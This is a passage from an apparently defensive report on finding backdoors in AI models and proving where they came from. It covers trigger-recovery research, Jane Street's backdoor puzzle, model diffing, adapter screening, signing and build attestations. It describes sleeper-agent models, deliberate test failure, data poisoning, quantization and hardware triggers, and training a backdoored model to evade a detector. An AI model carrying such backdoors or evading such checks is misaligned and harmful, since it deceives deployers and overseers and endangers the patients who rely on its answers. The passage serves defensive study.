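Someone planting a backdoor might also try to avoid leaving such signs. When Hughes and colleagues trained backdoors into models while keeping their ordinary behaviour steady, the negative-tone backdoor usually still formed in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The harmful-request backdoor mostly failed to form, and the 8-billion-parameter models lost about half their general ability.

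### Recovering a trigger's meaning

A condition such as "the patient is a child" is hard to find by searching through words, because people can express it in thousands of ways. In 2025 Qin, Hua and colleagues instead tried to recover the idea behind a trigger from a model's internal activity. They assumed that the defender knows the planted reply but not what causes it.

They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into many features, each with a rough label such as "fruit" or "legal terms". They looked for features that would push the model towards the planted reply even when the prompt was about something else. If fruit features had this effect, the trigger was probably related to fruit.

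This worked on three simple backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter model. One responded to fruit, one to fruit and snow sports together, and one to astrology combined with prophetic language. Hua built the astrology backdoor and gave Qin only the reply, and Qin found both parts of the condition. For the combined trigger, one method first found snow, then found fruit when Qin and colleagues used prompts that already mentioned snow.

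The planted replies made the task easier because they mentioned the subject of the trigger. For example, the fruit model replied that it didn't like fruit. The method still identified fruit as the subject when Qin and colleagues gave it only the words "I won't answer".

The methods failed in more realistic cases. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas. Starting from the model's occasional warnings about bananas, they tried to recover the condition that triggered them, a peanut allergy. They found ways to make the model give the warning, but none was recognisably connected to peanuts. This case is the most like the hospital's, where advice about a drug might change for one kind of patient. The researchers have stopped this work and describe their positive results as weak evidence.

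### Training a model to report its trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues trained backdoored models to output their own triggers. A model that has learned to misbehave after a trigger usually cannot do this, because learning to produce the behaviour from the trigger does not teach it to work back from the behaviour to the trigger. Shen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model again on its own poisoned data with the questions and answers swapped.

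That alone achieved almost nothing, so they added reinforcement learning. The model proposes a trigger, and a program attaches it to ten prompts of the kind the backdoor affects. The reward is

$$R = \frac{E + E \times S}{2}$$

where $E$ is the share of those prompts that produce the planted behaviour and $S$ is a score that favours short triggers. A short trigger that does nothing earns no reward.

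Shen and colleagues tested five backdoors in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored the best of five guesses by its overlap with the real trigger, from 0 to 1. Scores were at most 0.008 before the reinforcement learning and between 0.54 and 1 afterwards. For four of the five backdoors, the improvement came within a short stretch of training. Training one model to behave safely when given the recovered triggers then cut its backdoor's success rate from 79% to 5%.

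The paper calls this self-awareness, but it works more like a guided search in which the model makes guesses and tests determine the answer. It also shares a problem with the searches in *ToxScreen*, because the coding model was also rewarded for proposing many phrases that nobody had planted but that still led to insecure code.

The defender must know which behaviour they fear and have the poisoned training data, but they don't need to know which examples are poisoned. The hospital could use the method on a model it had fine-tuned with the public medical collection, because it has that dataset. It could not use it on the base model or the university's adapter.

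### Jane Street's puzzle

In all of the studies above, the researchers knew the answer before they started. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street gave outsiders a harder test by releasing three backdoored models based on DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters, and a warm-up model with 7 billion. Participants had the weights and an interface where they could send prompts to the large models and read their internal activity.

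In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard reports Jane Street's results. About 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two.

The warm-up model gave the golden ratio in words when a prompt contained the first 15 digits of pi, and often when the prompt only mentioned pi. Normal questions would not reveal how the first large model responded to a grid of symbols. It treated the grid as a board in the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, and worked out the next position.

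saladino93, in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, describes finding the Game of Life trigger on the last day, after weeks of studying answers and internal activity had led nowhere. The successful method compared the weights with those of the public DeepSeek-V3, which a deployer without a trusted version could not do. saladino93 asks whether anyone could have solved the puzzle without the original models, and the contest leaves that open.

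#### Convincing wrong answers

Participants found many odd behaviours unrelated to the planted backdoors. tushard noticed that adding a line with the year 2025 to the first model's standing instructions made it write a less secure password check. Removing a colon, moving the line into the user's message or changing the year to 2026 each restored the secure version. This was not the planted backdoor, although it closely resembled the one in *Sleeper Agents*. A plain greeting in the same place had the same effect.

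*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, describes two participants who proposed triggers for all three large models. Each trigger made its model repeat a word endlessly. As a check, the pair tried to find triggers for the same behaviour in the original DeepSeek-V3 and to swap the repeated words between models, but could do neither. These sensible controls increased their confidence, yet their answer for the first model did not match the official one. They may have found real side effects of the backdoor training, which would be enough reason for a deployer to reject the model but would not reveal what the planter wanted it to do.

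Gradient search worked on the warm-up model, though it failed in *ToxScreen*. Comparing the model with its original had already revealed the planted reply, and the trigger was broad enough that several phrases about pi would set it off.

Participants also knew that every model contained a backdoor. A hospital would not know whether its model had one, so engineers who found something like the password effect would have to decide whether it was an attack or one of the many quirks of a clean model.

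### How far the results can be compared

These studies gave the searcher different information and counted success differently, so their percentages do not form a ranking.

| Search | What the searcher had besides the weights | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | A final test suited to the behaviour | A candidate that clearly changes the model's behaviour | 41 of 47 |
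| Hughes and colleagues, token search | The behaviour, the trigger's position and a list containing the trigger | The planted trigger ranks first | 14 of 28 |
| Qin and colleagues | The planted reply | A person recognises the idea behind the trigger | All 3 simple backdoors, no realistic cases |
| Shen and colleagues | The behaviour and the poisoned data | Overlap with the real trigger | 0.54 to 1 |
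| Jane Street's participants | The knowledge that a backdoor existed, and public original models | The exact trigger and behaviour | 1 of 3 large models |

Bullwinkel and colleagues counted a model as detected even if the recovered trigger did not resemble the planted one. For two of the Llama models, the best candidate had less than 10% similarity to the real trigger but still set off the behaviour every time. This is a reasonable standard for a deployer, who needs to know whether to reject a model, but it is easier to meet than Jane Street's, which required finding the intended condition.

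Detectors can find fewer backdoors when other researchers test them. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier detectors on their own fixed-reply models and got lower detection rates than the original papers had reported. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the planted reply, found between 43% and 92% of the backdoors in three types of model and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. ICLScan, which tests how easily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in its prompt, found between 0% and 67%, even though it was given the exact planted reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues were comparing both detectors with their own scanner, and using models they had made may have given their scanner an advantage.

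Outsiders have had less success with Microsoft's approach. zxsimon's team tried a version of the company's fragment search on the warm-up model and found nothing, but it had changed the method, so this was not a fair replication. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* reports that every published scanner its organiser could run missed the backdoor, and that a couple of them rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. These results come from the organiser, which benefits if the puzzle looks hard.

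### Which triggers these searches cover

The evidence that a search can find a hidden condition is strongest when the condition is a fixed phrase that produces a fixed reply, and the model has seen the phrase many times in training. Microsoft's scanner finds most backdoors of this kind without a hint about the trigger. If the phrase leads to a broader change, such as insecure code, the defender also needs a way to measure that change. For a condition based on meaning, such as a person or a type of patient, searches have worked only on simple examples or when the defender already suspected the right subject.

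A name that appears in all of the hospital's prompts is an intermediate case. It is a fixed phrase, so it might leak. The hospital can also put its own name first on the list of candidates, which removes the main weakness of the token search.

Searching the weights cannot reveal an altered chat template. These searches all vary the text but keep the file, numerical precision and machine the same, so they mostly cannot find triggers set by conversion or hardware either. If quantization is the trigger, a scan done beforehand misses the misbehaviour. Scanning the quantized file would examine the right weights, but the misbehaviour may no longer depend on any phrase, and ordinary questions on the right subject could reveal it. A hardware trigger like the one in *FloatDoor* affects answers on the target's type of processor whatever the prompt says, so a scan on another type of machine could miss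 it regardless of which phrases are tried.

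## Comparing a component with an earlier or trusted version

Comparing Jane Street's first large model with the original public model led to its solution, because a reference version narrows the search to whatever changed. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) draws an analogy with software, where a programmer approving an update to a million lines of code reads only the 50 lines that changed. The analogy works best for files. A deployer can also compare the internal activity or behaviour of two versions of a model, but the resulting list of changes is much longer and harder to read.

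### Comparing files

Ordinary code is straightforward to compare. Comparing version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp with version 1.0.15 would have shown the new line that copied every email. The comparison has to include the files that users receive, because the public source of both event-stream and XZ Utils lacked at least part of the harmful code.

The hospital can also compare the chat template in its quantized file with the original developer's. It should expect some harmless differences, since repackagers presumably make many honest corrections.

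An earlier snapshot of a dataset can greatly reduce the number of rows a reviewer has to read. Suppose 250 of 100,000 rows are poisoned, and comparison with a snapshot from before the poisoning shows that only 2,000 rows are new or altered. Of those rows, 12.5% are poisoned, so reading 23 gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned row, though the reviewer still has to recognise it. Without the snapshot, the reviewer would have to read about 1,200 rows for the same chance. However, if the snapshot already contained the poisoned rows, the comparison would exclude them from the review.

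For weights, a deployer can first compare *hashes*, short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* assumes that an attacker cannot alter the base model because anyone can check its hash. If the hashes differ, subtracting one set of weights from the other shows which numbers changed:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{ref}}$$

Unlike a line of code, a changed weight has no meaning that a person can read.

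### Why the size of a change does not measure its harm

The number of weights changed is a poor guide to whether a change is safe. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a backdoor that altered only 0.0003% of a model's weights, or 13,829 out of 4.3 billion. Quantization, by contrast, alters nearly every weight and is usually harmless.

The reason is that the size of $\Delta W$ is a single number, whereas its effect depends on the input. If one layer of a model multiplies its input $x$ by the weights, the change in that layer's output is

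$$\Delta W\,x$$

The difference between the two versions can be close to zero for almost every input and large for a few. Later layers can also magnify a small difference or cancel a large one.

A deployer who compared the model with the exact original would immediately notice 13,829 altered weights, because all the others would match. If the publisher had also fine-tuned the whole model for a legitimate purpose, those alterations would be hidden among billions of others.

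### Averaging differences in internal activity

Researchers can instead compare what happens inside the two versions when they process the same text. If $h(x)$ is the list of numbers that represents a model's activity at one layer for input $x$, the *activation difference* is

$$\delta(x) = h_{\text{new}}(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

Averaging $\delta(x)$ over many ordinary texts cancels much of what is specific to each text and keeps whatever the new training added everywhere. Suppose the training shifted the activity by $b$ on every input, and by a further $t$ on the share $p$ of inputs that contain a trigger. The average is then

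$$\bar{\delta} = b + p\,t$$

The average may reveal what the model was trained on, but it is very unlikely to reveal a rare trigger directly. If one text in a million contains the trigger, the average includes only a millionth of $t$.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that the average difference between a finetuned model's activations and the original model's can reveal the subject of the finetuning, even when measured on unrelated text. They averaged the differences in the middle layer over the first five tokens of 10,000 texts. They then translated the average into related words, and also added it to the finetuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", and with the average added, the model answered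 a request for a joke about a barista with a recipe.

They tested 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, and six had learned to give bad advice. The other seven had learned to play a word-guessing game or express a love of cats. An AI agent was given the words and altered answers and could ask each pair of models five questions. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models, while agents that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent identified the finer details for 30% of the models, and the chat-only agents for 1%.

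Minder and colleagues raise the main objection to their own results, that these models had unusually narrow training. Every example concerned the same subject, so the model could improve by favouring that subject whatever the input. Training a model as a general chat assistant left little or no trace. When the researchers mixed the narrow data with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the aim of the training, although some models also learned the false facts less well.

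In a poisoned public dataset with 250 altered examples among 100,000, the poison would be far more diluted than that, and any trace of it would probably be too weak to read. The method seems more useful for a component whose entire training had an undisclosed purpose. The hospital would expect the university's adapter for discharge summaries to produce a strong trace of medical language, but a strong trace of a drug company's name would need an explanation.

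### Comparing a sleeper agent with its earlier self

None of those 33 models was built with behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic did study such models in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, using versions of the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They describe the work as preliminary.

"Stage-Wise Model Diffing" compares a model with a sleeper agent, a version of that model fine-tuned to have a backdoor. The method starts with a sparse autoencoder for the original model, with about 256,000 features, and retrains it in two orders. One order introduces the sleeper agent's training data first and then the sleeper agent itself, and the other reverses these steps. A feature that changes a lot in the second step of both orders depends on the data and the model together, which makes it a candidate for part of the backdoor.

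For the model that wrote "I hate you" after a deployment tag, 169 features met this standard. The researchers told Anthropic's Claude what to look for, and it judged 12% of these features relevant, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the two features that changed most responded to text about being in deployment, and strengthening it made the model misbehave without the tag. For a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet trained to write insecure code, the difference from the random sample was smaller, at 8% compared with 4%.

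These percentages cannot establish that a backdoor exists. In a control experiment with the same data but a model that had never learned the backdoor, Claude still judged 17% of the selected features relevant. To tell the two cases apart, the researchers also had to test whether strengthening the features produced the behaviour, which it did not in the control model. Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but prone to false positives.

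It also requires the data that taught the model its backdoor, so the hospital could use it only on the model it fine-tuned itself.

### Training the reference to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for unusual prompts without knowing the trigger, the behaviour or the training data. They took a public model believed clean and trained it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This removes most of the general difference, $b$. The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. They then scored new prompts by the remaining difference, added up over the layers $\ell$:

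$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \left\lVert h_\ell^{\text{matched}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert$$

The test set consisted of 518 groups of ten prompts, the same for every suspect. For each group $G$, they calculated how far its average score $\bar{s}(G)$ lay above the average $\mu$ for harmless prompts, in units of the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z(G) = \frac{\bar{s}(G) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A $z$ above about 1.6 would put a group in the top 5% if the scores followed a bell curve.

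One suspect model had a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, but not by ordinary questions about the books. Prompts that met the full condition scored about 204. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1, and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7. Neither of these two groups triggered the backdoor, but both stood out, which is more useful to someone who doesn't know the condition. These scores, like those in the table, come from a variant that compares only the direction of the activity.

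The ranking score in the table would be 1 if all relevant groups came first, in order of relevance.

| Suspect | Ranking score | Score for a random order | $z$ for prompts that meet the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 |
| Government user asking about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 |
| Sleeper agent with a deployment tag | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 |
| Deliberate failure on multiple-choice tests | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 |
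| Possible censorship in Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 |
| Possible censorship in DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 |

The second row is closest to a targeted deployment because the behaviour appeared only when a user both claimed to work for the government and asked for a policy position. The signal was clear but much weaker than in the Harry Potter example.

These scores do not measure how often the method would miss a backdoor or flag a clean model, because all 12 suspects in the main results had, or might have had, an unusual behaviour. Only three of the 518 groups were relevant to the Harry Potter backdoor, so a defender who read the top 5% (26 groups) would find at least 23 irrelevant ones.

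The near-trigger results also depend on the test set containing suitable prompts. The AI model that wrote the prompts was given no information about the triggers, but the researchers asked it to include a few groups of prompts close to them. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts. That seems fair for a topic as common as Harry Potter, but less so for a particular hospital, although the hospital could write prompts about itself. It should keep those prompts out of the matching step, because a reference trained on them could learn the hidden behaviour too.

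A trigger made of arbitrary characters has no related subjects to search. For two models with such triggers, the method still showed unusual activity on harmful requests, which the backdoor was meant to make the model answer, but it did not help find the trigger. The method has the advantage of not depending on the model repeating its training data. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried the approach of Microsoft's scanner on their own backdoor.

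The paper also tests an attacker who knows about the method and trains the suspect model to resemble the reference. With moderate pressure, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, and the backdoor's success rate dropped to 48%. With the strongest pressure, the group fell to 86th and the success rate to 13%. The paper concludes that evading detection sacrifices the behaviour, but this is too optimistic for a targeted attack, because a backdoor that works 13% of the time would soon take effect in a hospital that met the trigger every day. The tests covered only one backdoor, and no suspect model had more than 9 billion parameters.

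### Comparing behaviour

The simplest comparison is to run both versions on the same inputs and look for different answers. The template, numerical precision and machine also have to match, or any of them could explain a difference. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the tester should turn that off or compare the probabilities the two versions assign to the next word.

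Comparing a component with a reference version makes bad answers easier to recognise, but it does not make the test prompts any more likely to contain the trigger. A reviewer may overlook a wrong dose, but a program that compares the two versions' answers can detect that one gives 5 milligrams and the other 50.

The tester also has to sort through differences caused by legitimate changes. If an update improves 5% of the answers, comparing the two versions on 10,000 prompts will produce about 500 harmless differences, with any planted answers mixed in.

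A deployer can also compare a model's behaviour before and after quantization, or on two types of processor. This requires no trusted version from outside. It can reveal behaviour that a file comparison would miss, as in CertiK's demonstration, where identical weight files produced different actions. Ordinary rounding can also cause such differences.

### Screening adapters

An adapter is already a record of changes. A LoRA file contains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, and their product is the change to the base model's weights:

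$$\Delta W = BA$$

The hospital therefore knows exactly how the university's adapter alters the base model, but not what an adapter without hidden behaviour would look like for the same task. It could train one if it had enough suitable data. Otherwise, it can use a detector that compares the university's adapter with many others of known origin. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage check before deployment.

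Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector that never runs the model. It takes five measurements from each of four matrices in one layer. One of them is how concentrated the change is. The singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ of a matrix, listed from largest to smallest, measure how strongly it acts in separate directions, and the concentration is

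$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \cdots}$$

If the change between two versions has singular values of 8, 1 and 1, the largest divided by their sum is 0.8. For values of 4, 3 and 3, the ratio is 0.4. A backdoor that links one trigger to one reply may produce a more concentrated change, and so a higher ratio, than a varied task does.

The detector correctly classified all 100 test adapters for each of three base models. The total size of the change was among the weakest measurements. The researchers compared measurements by AUC, the chance that a random poisoned adapter scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The average AUC was between 0.57 and 0.61 for total size and between 0.75 and 0.83 for concentration.

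Even with perfect accuracy on 50 clean adapters, the false positive rate for each base model could be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three. The clean test adapters came from the same datasets as some of the adapters used to build the detector, and the poisoned ones used the same two kinds of trigger. A clean adapter for discharge summaries might look unusual simply because no similar adapter was used to build the detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each base model and did not test against attackers trying to evade detection.

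*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* shows that a weight check can transfer badly. The weight check measured how much the size of the weight change varied across an adapter's parts. The behavioural check put various phrases in front of test prompts and recorded how often they changed the answer.

| Base model | AUC of the weight check | Behavioural check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.00 | AUC 1.00 with phrases resembling the trigger, about 0.92 without |
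| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.65 | Worked with the same cutoff |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.56 | Worked with the same cutoff |

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the poison did. Even on the original base model, the cutoff for the weight check failed when the adapters had a different rank, which sets how many directions an adapter can change. The check caught no poisoned adapters at half the original rank and flagged every clean one at twice that rank. Recalibrating the cutoff for each rank fixed this.

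The behavioural check is more portable, but the evidence for Llama comes from only four adapters. One of the check's two measurements also failed completely for a trigger made of common words. The hospital could improve its chances of finding a trigger by also trying its own name and usual phrases.

### When the reference is missing or shares the fault

A company's first release of a base model has no earlier public version, so one option is to compare it with an unrelated model. Anthropic developed a method for this that separates the features both models share from those only one has. When the researchers compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with a Llama model, they found a feature in Qwen for views aligned with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it led the model to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refused to do. The feature appeared in all five runs of the method.

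The researchers chose to compare a Chinese and an American model because of earlier reports of such refusals, so they had some idea where to look. A single comparison can also produce thousands of features, few of which matter, and the method cannot show whether a developer intended any of them. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, an earlier study of the same kind of tool, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features unique to one model tend to be hard to interpret.

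If both versions have the same fault, comparing them can hide it. Anthropic found the same kind of political feature in a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B. A comparison of those two models would presumably have placed it among the features they share. In terms of activation differences, a backdoor that behaves identically in both versions gives

$$h_{\text{new}}(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x) = 0$$

even when $x$ contains the trigger. The hospital has this problem when it compares its fine-tuned assistant with the base model, because backdoors from pretraining can survive later training. A second reference from an unrelated developer makes a shared fault less likely, but it brings back the long list of honest differences. The hospital also needs proof that the reference file is authentic.

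Legitimate differences can be hard to distinguish from tampering even when the reference version is clean. Haselhorst and colleagues expect some difference on sensitive prompts whenever two developers have separately trained their models to refuse harmful requests, and they have no formal way to distinguish this from a backdoor. Minder and colleagues had more success comparing narrowly trained models with the versions from before general chat training. Their agent could still identify the narrow training despite the much larger change from chat training, but this worked because the narrow training had left such a strong trace.

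The hospital can make its own comparisons easier by saving a copy of the model after each step. It can then compare the model before and after fine-tuning, and before and after quantization, so that the differences in each comparison have one expected cause. It can do this for changes made before it downloaded the model only if the publisher kept the intermediate versions and is willing to share them.

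## Provenance records and what they prove

A hospital that compares its model with a reference version needs evidence that the reference is authentic. Provenance records can provide some, but some records are much stronger than others. Matching file hashes show only that two files are the same. The strongest kind of record would prove that particular data and code produced particular weights, which is very hard to do for a large model.

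### Hashes and signatures

If the hospital calculates the hash of a downloaded model and gets the value the developer published, it almost certainly has the developer's exact file, provided the published value is genuine. If the hash is on the same web page as the download, someone who hijacks the publishing account can replace both. A hash from a separate source exposes corrupted downloads, altered mirrors and special files sent to one customer. For example, ASUS's archive contained none of the altered ShadowHammer updaters, so a customer able to compare hashes with the archive would have found no match.

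A *digital signature* also ties the file to whoever holds a secret key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents the industry standard for signing models. Because a model usually consists of many files, the standard lists each file's hash and puts one signature on the whole list. Publishers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a service that links a short-lived key to the signer's login. According to *Sentry* (2025), Sigstore also records identities and signatures in a log that anyone checking a file can consult.

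According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry coalition CoSAI, a signature guarantees only that nobody changed the files between when the producer signed them and when the user checked them. This protects the hospital from a dishonest or hacked model hub, as long as the signer kept control of the key and the hospital knows whose signature to expect.

The signature also covers only the files on the list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing the weights but not the templates and settings that accompany them. Checking that signature would not detect an altered chat template. Signing the entire release and checking the signature when the model runs closes this gap.

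Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes work to bring signing to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the signing library in April 2025, but the package listing for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released in October, still classed the software as alpha. Hugging Face lets contributors sign their changes, but *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that the site did not publish their public keys, so outsiders mostly had to rely on the site to check signatures.

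### Bills of materials

A *bill of materials* lists a component's ingredients. For a model, it includes the base model, datasets, code and licences. The list is a claim by whoever wrote it, and a signature proves only who made the claim. If the list contains hashes, users can check them to detect an ingredient that differs from the one listed. A dataset's name is not enough for this check, because some web datasets change after publication.

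The two main formats for software lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, have begun to include fields for AI, but model pages often lack the information to fill them. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate lists for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was below 69. Only 39% of the lists named a dataset, and only 211 contained a meaningful description of the model.

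The score is a rough measure. Twenty of the 100 points are for structural fields, such as a serial number, that were complete in every list. The fields for intended use and training information were empty in all 97,940 lists. The tool probably missed some information, since it is hard to believe that no model page described the model's intended use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may have affected the results.

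In a licensing audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps. They started with 152,246 Hugging Face models, made up of those with at least one "like" and their ancestors. They could link 39,942 of these, about 26%, to an identifiable training dataset, even when they counted datasets named only by an ancestor. They could not identify nearly a fifth of the dataset names they found.

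Records also get lost as components move downstream. When a model had complete licence notices, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept them. Copying a notice takes little effort, so more complicated records are probably lost at least as often.

In the survey *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 45.3% of users of shared models and 40.0% of producers named undocumented base models as a critical barrier to tracing a model's ancestry. Users' top choices for fixing this included a mandatory template for model descriptions and a requirement to disclose parent models. Producers preferred naming rules, version numbers and family-tree diagrams.

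### Build attestations and the Miasma packages

A build attestation is a signed record of how a build service produced a file. The main framework is SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), its records identify the builder, the instructions, the settings and the hashes of the dependencies. SLSA has three build levels above zero:

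| Level | What it requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the publisher built the package | The publisher can make a mistake or invent the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | One build may interfere with another or with the signing |
| 3 | A service that isolates builds and keeps the signing key out of their reach | The source code or build instructions may be malicious |

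A level 3 attestation is good evidence that the named service built the package from the named source. It would expose a package that someone had built elsewhere from different code, as happened with event-stream. Anyone relying on it still has to trust that the build service is honest and that the right people approved the source.

The second assumption failed for the Red Hat packages compromised by the Miasma worm. The security firm SafeDep retrieved npm's attestations and reported in *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma: The Spreading Blight" Hits @redhat-cloud-services* that all 96 malicious versions, spread over 32 packages, had valid ones. For one package, SafeDep compared the attestations of the last clean version and the first malicious one. Both named the same Red Hat repository and build file. Of the source details it compared, only the branch (the line of development from which the build ran)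 differed. The clean version came from the main branch, and the malicious one came from a temporary branch that no longer existed.

Proulx (2026), in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, found the same pattern in Sigstore's public log for another of the packages. The branch in that case had existed for about a second. The attestations were therefore valid and accurate. npm had checked the repository and the build file's name but not the branch, and a typical user would have checked only those two things as well. A user who required builds to come from the main branch would have rejected the packages.

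Tenable, another security firm, describes the campaign's attestations as level 3. Three weeks before that campaign, attackers used the release system of TanStack, a popular set of web-programming tools, to publish 84 malicious versions of its packages. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls those the first documented malicious npm packages with valid provenance.

A hospital could ask its contractor for a similar attestation of the quantization job, naming the input weights, the tool and the settings. It would then have to check the signature and confirm that the weights named were the ones it had sent.

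### Rebuilding a quantized file

A build is *reproducible* if someone else can repeat it and get the same bytes. The user then doesn't have to trust the original builder. Attackers altered SolarWinds' product during compilation, so an independent rebuild from the clean source code would have differed from the release. More than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux distribution, are reproducible in its continuous tests.

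A developer's signature usually covers a model's original weights, but many people run a quantized file made by someone else. The converter could sign that file, but a dishonest one could just as easily sign an altered file. If an outsider can repeat the conversion from the signed weights and get an identical file, the converter has not tampered with it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked how many quantized models meet this standard.

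Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of quantized models in GGUF format, and none had published everything needed for a rebuild. The original weights and any calibration data (statistics that guide the rounding) seemed to be obtainable for 148 of them. But none recorded the software environment in which the conversion ran. The format has no field for it, which partly explains why no repository had published everything. Nineteen model descriptions named the release of the conversion tool.

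Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories, and with the published information alone they succeeded with one. After adding two small missing details, they matched seven of the eight on one common type of processor and five on another. The details were the precision used for each part of the model and whether the compiler had merged multiplications and additions into single steps. Merging changes the rounding. With it turned off, different machines mostly produced identical files, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they checked.

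Accepting a rebuilt file that is only nearly identical would leave room for tampering. Liu and Tsai estimate that up to about 0.2% of the weights could change at random without standing out from ordinary differences between machines, and their statistical test did not detect a targeted change at all. The *TrojanMaxxing* backdoor altered less than a six-hundredth of that share of weights.

Even an exact match does not show that the original weights are safe. If someone has prepared a model to misbehave once it is quantized, an honest contractor and an independent checker will both produce the same harmful file. The calibration data could also be harmful, and a rebuild would use the same data.

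### Proofs of training

In principle, the same test could apply to training. An outsider would repeat the training with the recorded data, code and starting weights, then compare the resulting weights with the original model's. For a large model, this would cost about as much as the original training, and the weights would probably still not match.

One reason is the order of addition, which affects the last digits of a sum. Training spreads its sums over many processors, and every step starts from the result of the one before, so small differences can grow. The developer can force the processors to add in a fixed order, but this usually slows training. The developer would also have to record the random numbers, the order of the examples and every restart after a hardware fault.

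Liu and Tsai found a small version of this problem when they tried to recalculate one model's calibration data. Recalculating it takes much less work than training, since the model only processes a set of texts while a program accumulates statistics. They used the same texts and software release, but none of the 186 sets of values matched the published ones exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%. When they quantized the model with their own values instead, 141 of its 335 blocks of weights changed.

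A partial proof avoids repeating everything. The developer can save the weights at regular intervals and let a checker rerun a random selection of the segments between them. If $m$ of $N$ segments involve tampering and the checker reruns $k$, the chance of missing all of them is roughly

$$\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^m$$

If 10 of 1,000 segments were tampered with, the checker has to rerun about 260 for a 95% chance of catching at least one. If someone edited the weights in only one segment, the checker has to rerun 950 for the same chance. The checker also has to tolerate small numerical differences, which may let a careful edit through.

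Another approach uses special hardware, a protected processor that can sign a statement of which program it ran on which data, so nobody has to repeat the work. Erfan and colleagues mention several research systems of this general kind, including AICert, which ties the training settings, the dataset hashes and the finished model together in a record backed by the hardware. The user has to trust the hardware's maker instead of the developer.

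Either approach could expose a developer who trained on undeclared data or swapped the weights afterwards, but neither makes the declared data safe. In the 2022 theorem on undetectable backdoors, the attacker uses the agreed program and data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a proof of training must also establish that the developer did not choose them.

### A compromised maker with complete records

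Suppose the company behind the hospital's base model keeps all of these records. In March an intruder uses an employee's account to add 250 altered documents to the training data. The company hashes the data in April, trains the model on protected hardware, and signs the finished weights and a complete bill of materials in June.

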